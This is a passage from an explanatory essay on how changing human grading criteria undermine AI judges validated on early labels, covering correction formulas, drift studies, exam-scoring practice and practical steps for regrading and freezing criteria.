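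### Why the correction returns the old standard

After the manager loosens her criterion, 55 per cent of the 200 replies are good, but the correction still gives 40 per cent. If the developer enters the new pass accuracy of 68 per cent, the formula gives 0.32 / 0.58, or 55 per cent. But measuring the new pass accuracy requires new labels. With the early labels, the formula estimates the share of replies the manager would have passed under her old criterion.

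The error is 15 percentage points because 15 per cent of the replies changed from bad to good. More generally, it equals the share that became good minus the share that became bad. If she loosens one criterion and tightens another, the changes can cancel out, and the corrected rate may be right even though the judge is wrong about many individual replies.

A confidence interval doesn't account for this error. If the judge grades 10,000 more replies of the same kind and passes 42 per cent, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 34 to 46 per cent, well below 55. Collecting more labels under the old criterion would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

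The abstract of their paper says that the method remains unbiased under "distribution shift", meaning that the share of good outputs can differ between the labeled sample and the outputs under evaluation. For example, the correction still works if 40 per cent of replies in the labeled sample are good and 60 per cent of next month's are, provided that "good" means the same thing in both. This does not extend to criteria drift, because the method relies on the judge's two accuracies staying the same. The manager's change of mind lowers the pass accuracy from 90 to 68 per cent, even though the judge has not changed.

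Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth and note that human labels are expensive, so developers collect them in advance and keep them fixed. This is a reasonable way to control costs, but it can leave a judge with an outdated standard. Their Chatbot Arena test couldn't have revealed the problem because they divided the votes at random, so any change in voters' standards would have affected both parts about equally. A harder test would measure the judge's errors on early votes and then estimate the win rates in later ones.

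### Comparing systems with an outdated judge

The correction can also make the worse system look better. In the earlier example, system A had 40 good replies to system B's 38, but B led by 50 to 45 once the manager accepted requests for a missing order number. Suppose the judge has the same 90 per cent accuracies under the old criterion and passes one in ten of the affected replies. The corrected rates are then 40 per cent for A and 38 per cent for B, so A still appears to be ahead.

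Relabeling the replies from one system isn't enough to fix this. If the manager regrades only A's replies, the judge's measured pass accuracy is 81 per cent. Applying that figure to both systems gives 45 per cent for A, which is right, and 43 per cent for B, 7 points too low. B asks for order numbers more often, so the judge makes more mistakes on B's good replies than on A's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this kind of error in cases where one model's answers are harder for the judge to grade than another's. The paper focuses on the denominator of the correction formula, which is pass accuracy plus rejection accuracy minus 1 and is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any error in the figures that go into it. For the shop's judge, J falls from 0.80 to 0.58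 when the manager changes her criterion.

In one of Fiedler's tests, two models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge had a J of 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. When a comparison on biology used the same error figures for both models, the result was confidently negative even though the true difference was positive. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large gap in J between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

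Those judges were much worse than the one in the shop example, so most developers should expect smaller errors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a correction is always better than none. A new criterion that affects two systems differently creates the gap Fiedler describes, even if the judge initially performed equally well on both.

A correction is useless when the judge cannot detect a fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor AI agents handling customers' transactions, and reports that the judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that occurred. It argues that if such a judge reports no faults, nobody can put a limit on the real number without separate human data. The same is true of a judge whose prompt was written before the manager thought of refund promises. It may reject a few replies that contain them for other reasons, but its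 report of no refund promises cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

### A judge tuned on mixed labels

So far the judge has consistently followed an outdated standard. A different problem arises if the manager changes her criterion while labeling and the developer tunes the judge prompt on all her labels. In the earlier version of the example, she loosens the criterion after 100 replies, so 15 of the 30 affected replies are labeled "bad" and the other 15 "good".

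No sensible rule separates these two groups, because they differ only in when she read them. But a tuning process that keeps adjusting the prompt to match the labels may find an accidental one. Perhaps the 15 she accepted all happened to include an apology. A judge that accepts requests for an order number only when they come with an apology would match all 200 labels, though the manager has never held that rule. It agrees with each of her standards, old and new, on only 185 replies. A judge that applied her new standard perfectly would score only 92.5 per cent on the mixed labels, so the developer would choose the worse judge.

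Testing the judge on labels the developer set aside doesn't solve the problem if those labels come from the same batch. The apology rule should match only about half of the affected labels there, so it no longer looks better than a judge that applies her new standard. But it doesn't look worse either, because that judge also matches only about half of them.

If the developer measures the original judge against the mixed labels, the corrected share of good replies is 47.5 per cent, which also falls between the correct figures under the manager's old and new standards.

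A judge that follows an abandoned standard is easier to repair than one tuned on mixed labels. Its mistakes are concentrated in one recognizable kind of reply and all go in the same direction, so once somebody notices them, a sentence in the prompt may be enough to fix them. The judge tuned on mixed labels can give different verdicts on two nearly identical replies, and the developer may not be able to find the wording in the prompt that causes this. At Netflix, raters write a reason for every text they fail, and the tuning process treats a rejection for the wrong reason as a mistake. Written reasons could help with mixed labels, because "doesn't say where the parcel is" would show that a label came from the old reading of the criterion. Somebody would still have to tell the tuning process that this reason no longer counts.

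### An evaluator tuned to last month's ratings

Zhang and colleagues ran the only experiment among these studies that tuned an AI evaluator to people's ratings and then went back to the same people. At Duke University, 63 researchers from six departments rated research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, a researcher saw six AI-generated ideas and one control, an idea the team had taken from a recent published paper in the researcher's field. The control was the same both times, and participants didn't know an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

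The system had generated 100 candidate ideas for each person. In the first wave, an AI evaluator chose six of them using weights that the researchers had set by hand. The researchers then tuned the evaluator to the first-wave ratings by fitting a line for each quality that converted the evaluator's scores into human ones, and estimating how much each quality contributed to the overall score. On ideas held back from the tuning, the tuned evaluator had a prediction error of 1.86, compared with 15.35 for one that weighted the qualities equally. It then chose six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave.

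The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but ratings of the control, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which was not significantly different from zero. They conclude that the gains from tuning to a fixed snapshot of people's judgment were transient.

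Caution is justified, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The rise in the control was not statistically significant (p = 0.12, confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and it was significant under only one of the eight ways the researchers tried of handling outliers. The reported effect size implies that one person's score for the control typically changed by about 2.2 points up or down, five times the average rise. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, so a single repeated idea per person is a noisy measure of how that person's standard changed.

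The corrected gain is uncertain because the measure subtracted to calculate it is noisy. Its confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no gain and the full 0.29 points. The experiment therefore failed to confirm the gain, but it did not show that the gain vanished.

Other results in the study suggest that the drift may have been smaller. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves, so people rated them twice. Among the ideas that appeared in only one wave, those in the second scored 0.57 points higher. Since the average for all the AI ideas rose by 0.29, ratings of the repeated ideas must have stayed roughly level. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it doesn't fit well with a general rise of 0.44.

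A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas again, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which was also not significant. This is another sign that 0.44 may be too high, although the group saw no new ideas in the second wave, so its result can't rule out an effect of seeing new ones. The ideas that weren't repeated gained 0.12 points after correction, but that could easily be chance too.

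The most important qualification is that the researchers found no significant change between the waves in how much weight people gave each of the eight qualities. If people rated every idea more generously but kept the same priorities, the best six of the 100 ideas would stay the same. An evaluator tuned to those priorities in the first wave should therefore have remained a good guide to choosing ideas in the second. More generous ratings can make the new selection look better than it is without making the evaluator outdated. If there was no real gain, a simpler explanation is that the tuning never improved the selection.

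The mix of people also changed. The evaluator learned from 41 faculty members, but it then chose ideas for a final sample of 63 people, of whom only 21 were faculty. The rest were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and research staff. Any mismatch between the two groups would reduce the gain, even if nobody's standards changed.

The experiment is best read as evidence about measuring progress. Without the control, the team could have reported a 0.29-point improvement that their data don't firmly support. The experiment doesn't show that an evaluator tuned to early ratings goes out of date within a month.

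### Can clearer instructions replace new labels?

Labels cost money, so a developer who suspects that a judge prompt is out of date might try to improve its wording without asking the manager for more. One way is to run several judges and see where they disagree, since disagreement often means that a criterion is unclear. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google.

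Han and Kim split the grading instructions for three existing datasets into 75 small criteria and had the judges apply them to a sample of outputs. A language model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of the other criteria. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

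On the first dataset, 400 summaries of news articles, the rewriting increased the judges' agreement with each other, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with three human experts didn't improve. Kendall's tau between the judges' average scores and the experts' was 0.50 before and 0.49 after, a difference well within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria.

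Han and Kim explain that, without labels, a model can't determine which reading of an unclear criterion the human graders intended. Suppose five judges disagree about whether a request for an order number "answers the customer's question". A model could resolve the disagreement by adding that a reply must say where the parcel is. All five judges would then agree on the manager's old reading. A developer who took their agreement as a sign of quality would trust the judges more, even though they were now applying the wrong rule.

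Three of the study's five judges belong to Anthropic's Claude family, as does the model that rewrote the criteria, so the rewriting may have suited those judges especially well. The model also rewrote each criterion only once. The experts' scores are old labels that Han and Kim treat as fixed, so the study can't show whether those experts would still give the same scores. But the reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on these limits. If the manager has changed her mind, comparing judges won't reveal it, because none of them has any information about her.

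Adding her new criterion to the prompt is better, but the judge may still misapply it. One criterion in the medical dataset passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. A developer would not have found this error by reading the prompt alone. The 90 per cent from the early validation applies only to the old prompt, so a revised prompt has no validation score until somebody compares its verdicts with current labels.

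### Which criteria hold up?

Early validation holds up best when the check doesn't depend on the manager's opinion. A program can count the words in a reply correctly whatever she thinks of long replies. If she decides that the limit should be 150 words instead of 120, the developer can change one number and rerun the program on every old reply without asking her to relabel any. Five of the nine participants in the EvalGen study said that an automated check could grade some criteria better than they could, and word count is an obvious example.

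People can disagree even about a format criterion, as P5 and P9 did over "#Nike". When criteria change, the evidence that a program detects a particular feature still holds, but the decision that the feature matters may not.

| Criterion | What the early validation still shows | What can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has a greeting and a signature | The program can find them | The shop changes its template |
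| The reply is under 120 words | The program counts correctly | The manager changes the limit |
| The facts match the return policy | The judge can compare a reply with the policy | The policy changes, on a known date |
| The tone is polite | The judge can tell very rude replies from very warm ones | The manager moves her threshold |
| The reply answers the question | Very little, if she now reads the criterion differently | She meets a case she hadn't foreseen |
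| The reply makes no promises the shop can't keep | Nothing, if she added this after labeling | Her early labels ignore it |

For tone, it helps if the judge gives a score instead of a pass or fail. If the manager becomes stricter but would still rank the replies in the same order, the developer can raise the passing score. This requires some new labels near the cut-off, but not a new prompt.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares AI judges with human raters on several measures of voice-assistant performance. It finds that a correction for the judge's errors works best on measures that people score consistently, where it makes little difference which person supplies the labels. The judges departed furthest from the human raters on safety measures, and the paper recommends that people keep checking those.

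People can score a simple-sounding criterion inconsistently. In the study at Duke, clarity was the least stable of the eight qualities, with a kappa of 0.28 between the two waves, compared with 0.60 for originality. This may be due to the ideas rather than the criterion, because a language model had rewritten them all in the same format. They probably didn't differ much in clarity, and small differences are hard to score the same way twice. A developer should therefore measure how consistently people apply a criterion to the actual outputs rather than guess from its name.

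Programs may also be able to check only a small part of what people care about. Han and Kim's procedure included a step for assigning criteria to four simple programs, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting errors and overlap with the source text. The model used for this step found no match for any of the 75 criteria. A larger set of programs might have matched some, but most of the instructions people write for grading summaries and conversations require judgment.

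## How can one grade and validate while criteria are still moving?

A grader can let her criteria change while she reads a first batch, then write them down, regrade the early outputs, and freeze the criteria before anyone tests a judge against her labels. Afterwards she needs a fixed set of outputs to regrade so she can notice the next shift. Nobody seems to have compared the whole sequence with grading once, and some steps have better support than others.

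| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Read a first batch and note what is wrong | Practitioners' experience, and two people in the EvalGen study |
| Write dated criteria and label each one separately | Experience, and requests from people in the EvalGen study |
| Regrade early outputs without seeing the old labels | Experiments in which people's labels changed, and long practice in exam scoring |
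| Keep the new criterion, restore the old one, or split it | Reasoning only |
| Freeze the criteria and validate the judge on new outputs | Statistical reasoning, and standard practice in machine learning |
| Regrade a fixed set of outputs later | Chatbot Arena votes, the study of scientists at Duke, and exam scoring |

### Reading before writing the criteria

The most detailed practical advice comes from Hamel Husain, who teaches engineers to evaluate AI products, and Shreya Shankar, who led the EvalGen study. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they recommend starting with about 100 varied traces, each the complete record of one user session. Someone who knows the product reads at least 30 of them without help and writes free-text notes on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view.

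After that, an AI agent can search the remaining traces for similar faults, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar think that suggestions made before this point could bias her. The EvalAssist study offers some support, since some participants changed their own verdicts after reading the judge's explanation. The reader continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the ones she has, which qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*.

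hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a longer collection of the pair's answers to common questions, explains why a detailed list of criteria should wait. Reviewers can become so focused on checking each item that they overlook problems outside the list. In one example, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as company policy requires, and the reviewer realizes only after reading a few conversations that customers find this frustrating.

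The same guide advises reviewers to write down problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link that the AI can't fetch. This seems useful because graders who excuse whatever the system can't do will soon adjust their standards to fit it.

However, a grader who starts without a list may overlook things the outputs never mention, as the dietitians may have done with follow-up questions. The manager could spend ten minutes writing down what she expects, put the list away while she reads, and compare it with her reading notes at the end.

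The figures of 30 and 100 don't come from an experiment. Even if 30 replies reveal nothing new, faults she hasn't seen could still affect almost one reply in ten. hamel.dev's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests a smaller routine, in which one expert spends 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. This sample is large enough to catch common new faults but not rare ones.

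Husain and Shankar call their advice "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". They base it on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Shankar wrote both this guidance and the study that named criteria drift, so the two sources are not independent.

### One verdict per criterion

When the manager has finished reading, she sorts her notes into groups of similar faults and counts them. Each group that matters becomes a criterion with a definition, a passing example, a failing example, and a date.

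The guide on hamel.dev recommends a pass or fail verdict over a score from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. Where degrees matter, it suggests several yes-or-no checks, such as whether a reply includes each of five expected facts. This partly answers P3's complaint in the EvalGen study that failure is a matter of degree.

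The manager then labels each criterion separately. Four of the nine EvalGen participants asked for this, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that these labels would let a tool adjust the criteria and checks more precisely.

Separate labels for each criterion are especially useful when criteria change. If the manager grades 200 replies on five criteria and then changes her idea of politeness, only 200 of her 1,000 verdicts are in doubt. With one overall label per reply, she couldn't tell which of the bad replies she had rejected for being impolite, and she would have to reread them all. Separate labels take longer to give, though, and nobody has measured whether they are steadier. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* confused criteria that had separate names.

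She should also save a brief explanation, the date and the criteria version with each failure. Software for grading exams and homework shows why.

### How grading software applies a changed rubric

Shankar and colleagues suggest that people who grade AI outputs should regrade earlier work when they revise their criteria, as teachers do when they revise a rubric. Gradescope's *Grading submissions with rubrics* describes a program built for this. The grader can start with a blank rubric, add items such as "no unit, minus 2 points" as she reads, and attach each item to every paper with that fault.

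The University of Manchester's *Managing submissions and grading a Gradescope homework assignment* warns staff that a change to a rubric item's points or description applies to every student they have already graded. If a grader decides after 30 papers that the deduction for a missing unit should be one point instead of two, she changes one number, and every earlier student with that deduction gets a point back without anyone reopening a paper.

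The program applies decisions but doesn't reread papers. Suppose she rewrites the item as "no unit or wrong unit". A paper with a wrong unit that she had already let pass still has no deduction, because she never attached the item to it. Gradescope can list the papers that carry an item, so to loosen a criterion she can open the list and remove the item wherever it no longer applies. Tightening a criterion is harder because she has to look through the papers that aren't on the list.

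If the shop manager wrote "doesn't say where the parcel is" beside each reply she failed for that reason, she can quickly find the replies that ask for an order number and reconsider them. But her notes won't help her find the refund promises she passed without noticing, because she wrote nothing beside them. The named groups in structured labeling have the same limit.

Automatic updates also carry a risk. *What's new in Gradescope*, from the program's owner, Turnitin, introduces a lock that stops people from editing a rubric but still lets graders apply it. Turnitin says the lock is meant to prevent accidental edits and for use in large courses, where many graders must apply the same criteria. These guides explain what the software does but offer no evidence that marks become more accurate.

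### Regrading without the old labels

When the manager knows she has changed a criterion, she can reread the outputs it affects. To find a shift she hasn't noticed, she has to regrade a sample of early outputs without seeing her old labels. Otherwise she may repeat an earlier grade for the sake of consistency, as P8 did. Shuffling the outputs and mixing them with new ones helps keep her from recognizing those she has graded before. Zhang and colleagues took similar precautions in their study of scientists.

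If she regrades the replies on the same afternoon, she may still remember her old labels and will probably look more consistent than she is. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks, and the scientists had a median gap of 23 days. But waiting several weeks delays the project and gives other influences time to change her mind. She could correct the affected labels at once and test for an unnoticed shift two or three weeks later.

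### Nine changed labels

Suppose she regrades 50 early replies and changes nine labels. If her standard hasn't moved, and she is only inconsistent, each change should be as likely to go from bad to good as from good to bad. The nine changes are then like nine tosses of a fair coin. A *sign test* gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one she got. For eight changes one way and one the other, it is:

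p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 20 / 512 ≈ 0.04

Nine changes, each toward "good" or "bad", can form 2⁹, or 512, sequences. In one sequence, every change goes toward "good", and in nine, exactly one goes toward "bad". Doubling that total of 10 also counts the equally uneven splits toward "bad". The calculation leaves out the 41 replies whose labels she didn't change.

| Changes one way | Changes the other way | p |
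|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 |

Eight changes to good and one to bad therefore point to a shift, and the share of good replies has risen by 14 percentage points. Scatter would produce a split such as five and four. But she should still read the nine replies, because a reinterpreted criterion can produce the same split.

The test also misses many real shifts. If four out of five of her changes go toward good in the long run, nine changes will split eight to one or more unevenly only about 44 per cent of the time. With five changes or fewer, even a unanimous split can't reach the usual 5 per cent level. A result of 0.18 therefore doesn't show that her standard has stayed the same, and it is a reason to regrade more outputs.

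### Which outputs to regrade

Exam programs have long used this kind of check. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in the United States reuses some questions and monitors whether scorers agree with the scores from earlier years, a practice it calls trend scoring. NCES, the statistics agency that runs NAEP, also requires scorers to show that their scores are consistent with previous years' before they start, and has a second person score 5 to 25 per cent of the answers.

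Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the choice of answers to rescore can make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't. Exam programs often choose an equal number of answers from each score level so that the check includes rare scores. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each, and applied a standard paired test to the original scores and the rescores. When raters hadn't changed, the test gave far too many false alarms on these balanced samples. It was reliable when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original answers.

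The same thing can happen to the manager. Suppose she labels 500 replies, 400 good and 100 bad. Her standard stays the same, but if she regraded them all, she would switch 40 from good to bad and 40 from bad to good. She takes a sample of 100 to check for drift.

| Sample of 100 replies | Expected changes, bad to good | Expected changes, good to bad | p for that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the batch (80 good, 20 bad) | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
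| Balanced (50 good, 50 bad) | 20 | 5 | 0.004 |

The balanced sample makes her look much more lenient, although her standard hasn't changed. She gave "bad" labels less often, so ordinary slips make up a larger share of them, and a sample with extra "bad" labels contains extra slips to reverse. Regrading only the replies she labeled "bad" would make this bias worse, because labels could change only from "bad" to "good". Rereading just those replies is a quick way to repair labels after she knowingly loosens a criterion, but it can't show whether her standard has moved.

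Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a method that works with any mix of answers. It needs a second set of scores from the time of the first scoring. For all the answers that first got a 3, for example, the method compares these second scores with the scores that later raters give. Ordinary disagreement affects both sets alike, so a difference between them points to drift. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was about 2 per cent or less on average, however the researchers chose the answers. The method was weakest at detecting small shifts with only 50 answers.

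To use this method, the manager would have to regrade some replies before her criteria could change, which is hard when they can change within an hour. Drawing the sample at random from the early outputs is simpler for most teams.

In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) studied the same problem by direct calculation. According to the paper's summary, the misleading results also arise when a scoring program does one of the two scorings. A developer who checks a new judge on a balanced sample of an old judge's verdicts should therefore expect the same false alarms.

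### Keep, restore or split

Exam programs and teachers respond to a shift in opposite ways. An exam program tries to hold raters to the old standard so that this year's scores mean the same as last year's. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how programs slip answers that experts have already scored into a rater's pile. If the rater's scores are too far from the experts', the program may retrain her, rescore her work or dismiss her. A teacher who improves a rubric halfway through a pile regrades the earlier papers with the new version. For each criterion, the manager has to decide whether to hold graders to the old standard or regrade earlier work by the new one.

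If she finds a good reason for the change that has to do with customers, and would apply the new criterion to another system's replies, she should keep it and correct her early labels. If she has only got used to a common fault, she should restore the old criterion and correct her recent labels instead.

When a criterion has come to cover two things, a grader can split it into two criteria. The manager now accepts requests for an order number and rejects replies that recite usual delivery times, so "answers the customer's question" no longer describes her verdicts well. She could replace it with "asks for any detail it needs" and "gives information about this particular order". Each criterion has its own labels, and changing one later doesn't affect the other.

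She can also split the scores into separate series by date. Donoghue and Sgammato mention that an exam program may have to treat a question used on two occasions as two different questions, and in extreme cases drop it. The shop could end one series in March and start another, after grading one batch under both versions of the criteria to measure how much the scores differ.

None of these studies tested whether graders choose well among the options. It seems wise to choose before calculating which system gains from the change, since people in the hiring experiments shifted their criteria to favor the applicant they preferred.

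### Freezing the criteria and validating the judge

Once she has decided, the manager stops editing the criteria until the validation is over. She writes any new ideas on a separate list for the next version. Her own standard may still shift, even though the written criteria are fixed. In the experiments with colored dots, people's idea of blue shifted even when the researchers told them to be consistent. She should therefore mix some replies she has already graded, unmarked, into the validation batch.

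For each kind of failure that needs a judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 examples labeled by a trusted expert. Between 10 and 20 per cent of these can serve as examples in the judge prompt. Another 40 to 45 per cent form the development set, which the developer uses to find and fix the judge's mistakes. The remaining 40 to 45 per cent form the test set, which the developer leaves alone until the end. Each of these two sets should ideally contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

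These numbers give only a rough measure of the judge. If it rejects 36 of 40 bad replies in the test set, its measured accuracy on bad replies is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 per cent.

Failures can also be hard to find. If 5 per cent of replies have a particular fault, the manager would have to read about 1,200 random replies to collect 60 examples for the two sets. hamel.dev recommends searching for likely failures, while keeping some random traces in each batch to catch faults that nobody is searching for. A test set with extra failures can still measure how often the judge passes good replies and rejects bad ones, because the developer calculates these two figures separately. But it would give a misleading figure for the share of good replies.

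Husain and Shankar suggest reusing labels from the first reading when they match the failure in question. That saves work, but those labels may be out of date. Regrading fixes that, but the manager wrote her criteria in response to the replies from that first reading, so a judge that follows the criteria will probably do better on them than on new ones. The regraded replies can go into the prompt or the development set, but the test set should contain only replies she first saw after the freeze.

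It would also make sense to label the test set last. A developer who studies the judge's mistakes often finds that the criterion is at fault. According to the advice on hamel.dev, trouble deciding whether an example passes is a sign that the definition needs work. If the definition changes at this stage, the manager has to regrade the development set, but she hasn't spent time labeling the test set. When she labels it, she shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

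### Keeping some outputs unchanged

After the validation, the shop sets aside perhaps 50 replies, along with the emails they answer, and mixes them into later batches. Chen and colleagues' correction using unchanged pairs removed most of the apparent decline of models on Chatbot Arena. The Duke study repeated a single idea, and the results showed how noisy one item is. Even 20 replies may be too few. If the manager changes a fifth of the labels when regrading, that is four changes, and even if all four go in the same direction, the p-value is still 0.125.

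Suppose in January she accepts 60 per cent of the 50 fixed replies and 70 per cent of the new ones. In June she accepts 50 per cent of the fixed replies and still 70 per cent of the new ones. If she has become stricter about both by the same amount, the system has improved by about 10 points, although its pass rate hasn't changed. But a 10-point fall on 50 replies is only five replies. Eight replies could have changed from good to bad and three from bad to good, which would give a p-value of 0.23, so she would need another month or two of regrading before she could rely on the result.

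She will start to recognize the replies if they never change, so the shop could replace a few at a time and keep enough old ones to compare each period with the last.

The fixed replies test the grader, so nobody should update them or use them to tune the system. The advice on hamel.dev about aging data, by contrast, is sensible for examples that test the product. The guide recommends updating those examples as the product and its users change, retiring checks that always pass or running them less often, and accepting that scores from different periods may not be comparable. For long-term progress, it suggests figures such as how many customers leave.

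The guide also suggests how often to review traces. Teams typically review at least 100 new ones every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. The guide recommends another review after a new model, a changed prompt, an incident or a rise in complaints. Criteria are also most likely to change at these times.

### What regrading costs

Grading 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour means spending 36 to 90 seconds on each. At that pace, regrading 50 outputs would take 30 to 75 minutes, and labeling 200 outputs on one criterion would take two to five hours. If a criterion then changes, much of that work may have to be redone. Husain and Shankar say they spent 60 to 80 per cent of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects.

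Using fewer judges is probably the best way to save time. hamel.dev recommends fixing the system's prompt first, because many failures come from preferences nobody had written down, and using ordinary code wherever a simple rule is enough. A judge needs more than 100 labels and weekly maintenance, so it is best kept for failures that persist. A team that expects its criteria to move has even more reason to be selective, because it has to revalidate each judge after a change.

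### One decider or several

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" who has the final say on quality. For customer support, it might be the customer service director. Other people can contribute, but one person decides, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments.

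Having a single decider also makes it clear whose standard a judge should follow and who may change it. But there are no other graders' labels to compare with hers to detect that her standard has moved, so a company with one decider needs blind regrading more than one with a panel. If she leaves, her written reasons will be most of what remains of her standard.

Larger companies, or those that serve several cultures, may need more graders. In that case, hamel.dev advises the graders to label the same examples independently before discussing them. They then identify which part of the criteria caused each disagreement, add a rule that would settle similar cases, and relabel the affected examples. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. Discussing first would hide the disagreements, and discussion at any stage can pull everyone toward the most persuasive person's view.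 The group can also use the fixed replies to check whether its shared standard has moved.

The guide cautions against hiring outside labelers for the first reading, because they lack knowledge that a product expert may never have put into words. It accepts them for mechanical tasks once the company has settled the criteria. This fits the evidence on drift, because an outsider who meets an unforeseen case has no authority to change the criterion and may not report the case.

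The recommendation to use a single decider is based on experience. An experiment could test it by giving some teams one decider and others a panel, changing the AI system halfway through, and comparing how soon each group noticed that its early labels were out of date.

### When to compare instead of grade

If the shop only wants to know whether June's system is better than January's, the manager doesn't need to decide what counts as good. The developer can run June's system on a sample of January's emails, show her both systems' replies in random order without saying which is which, and ask her to choose the better one. A higher acceptance threshold should hardly affect her choice, and the comparison uses no labels from January. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend relative verdicts or fixed reference items for comparisons across time.

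This method is safer when the standard is moving and she is choosing between two clearly different versions. It is less reliable when the replies are nearly equal or when she has added a criterion, so she should write down why she chose each reply.

Relative verdicts can't show whether a reply is good enough to send, since the better of two replies may still promise a refund date that the shop can't guarantee. A judge that blocks bad replies needs absolute verdicts to learn from and be tested against. The shop therefore still has to date, regrade and freeze its criteria, though it could do this only for the few that decide whether a reply goes out.
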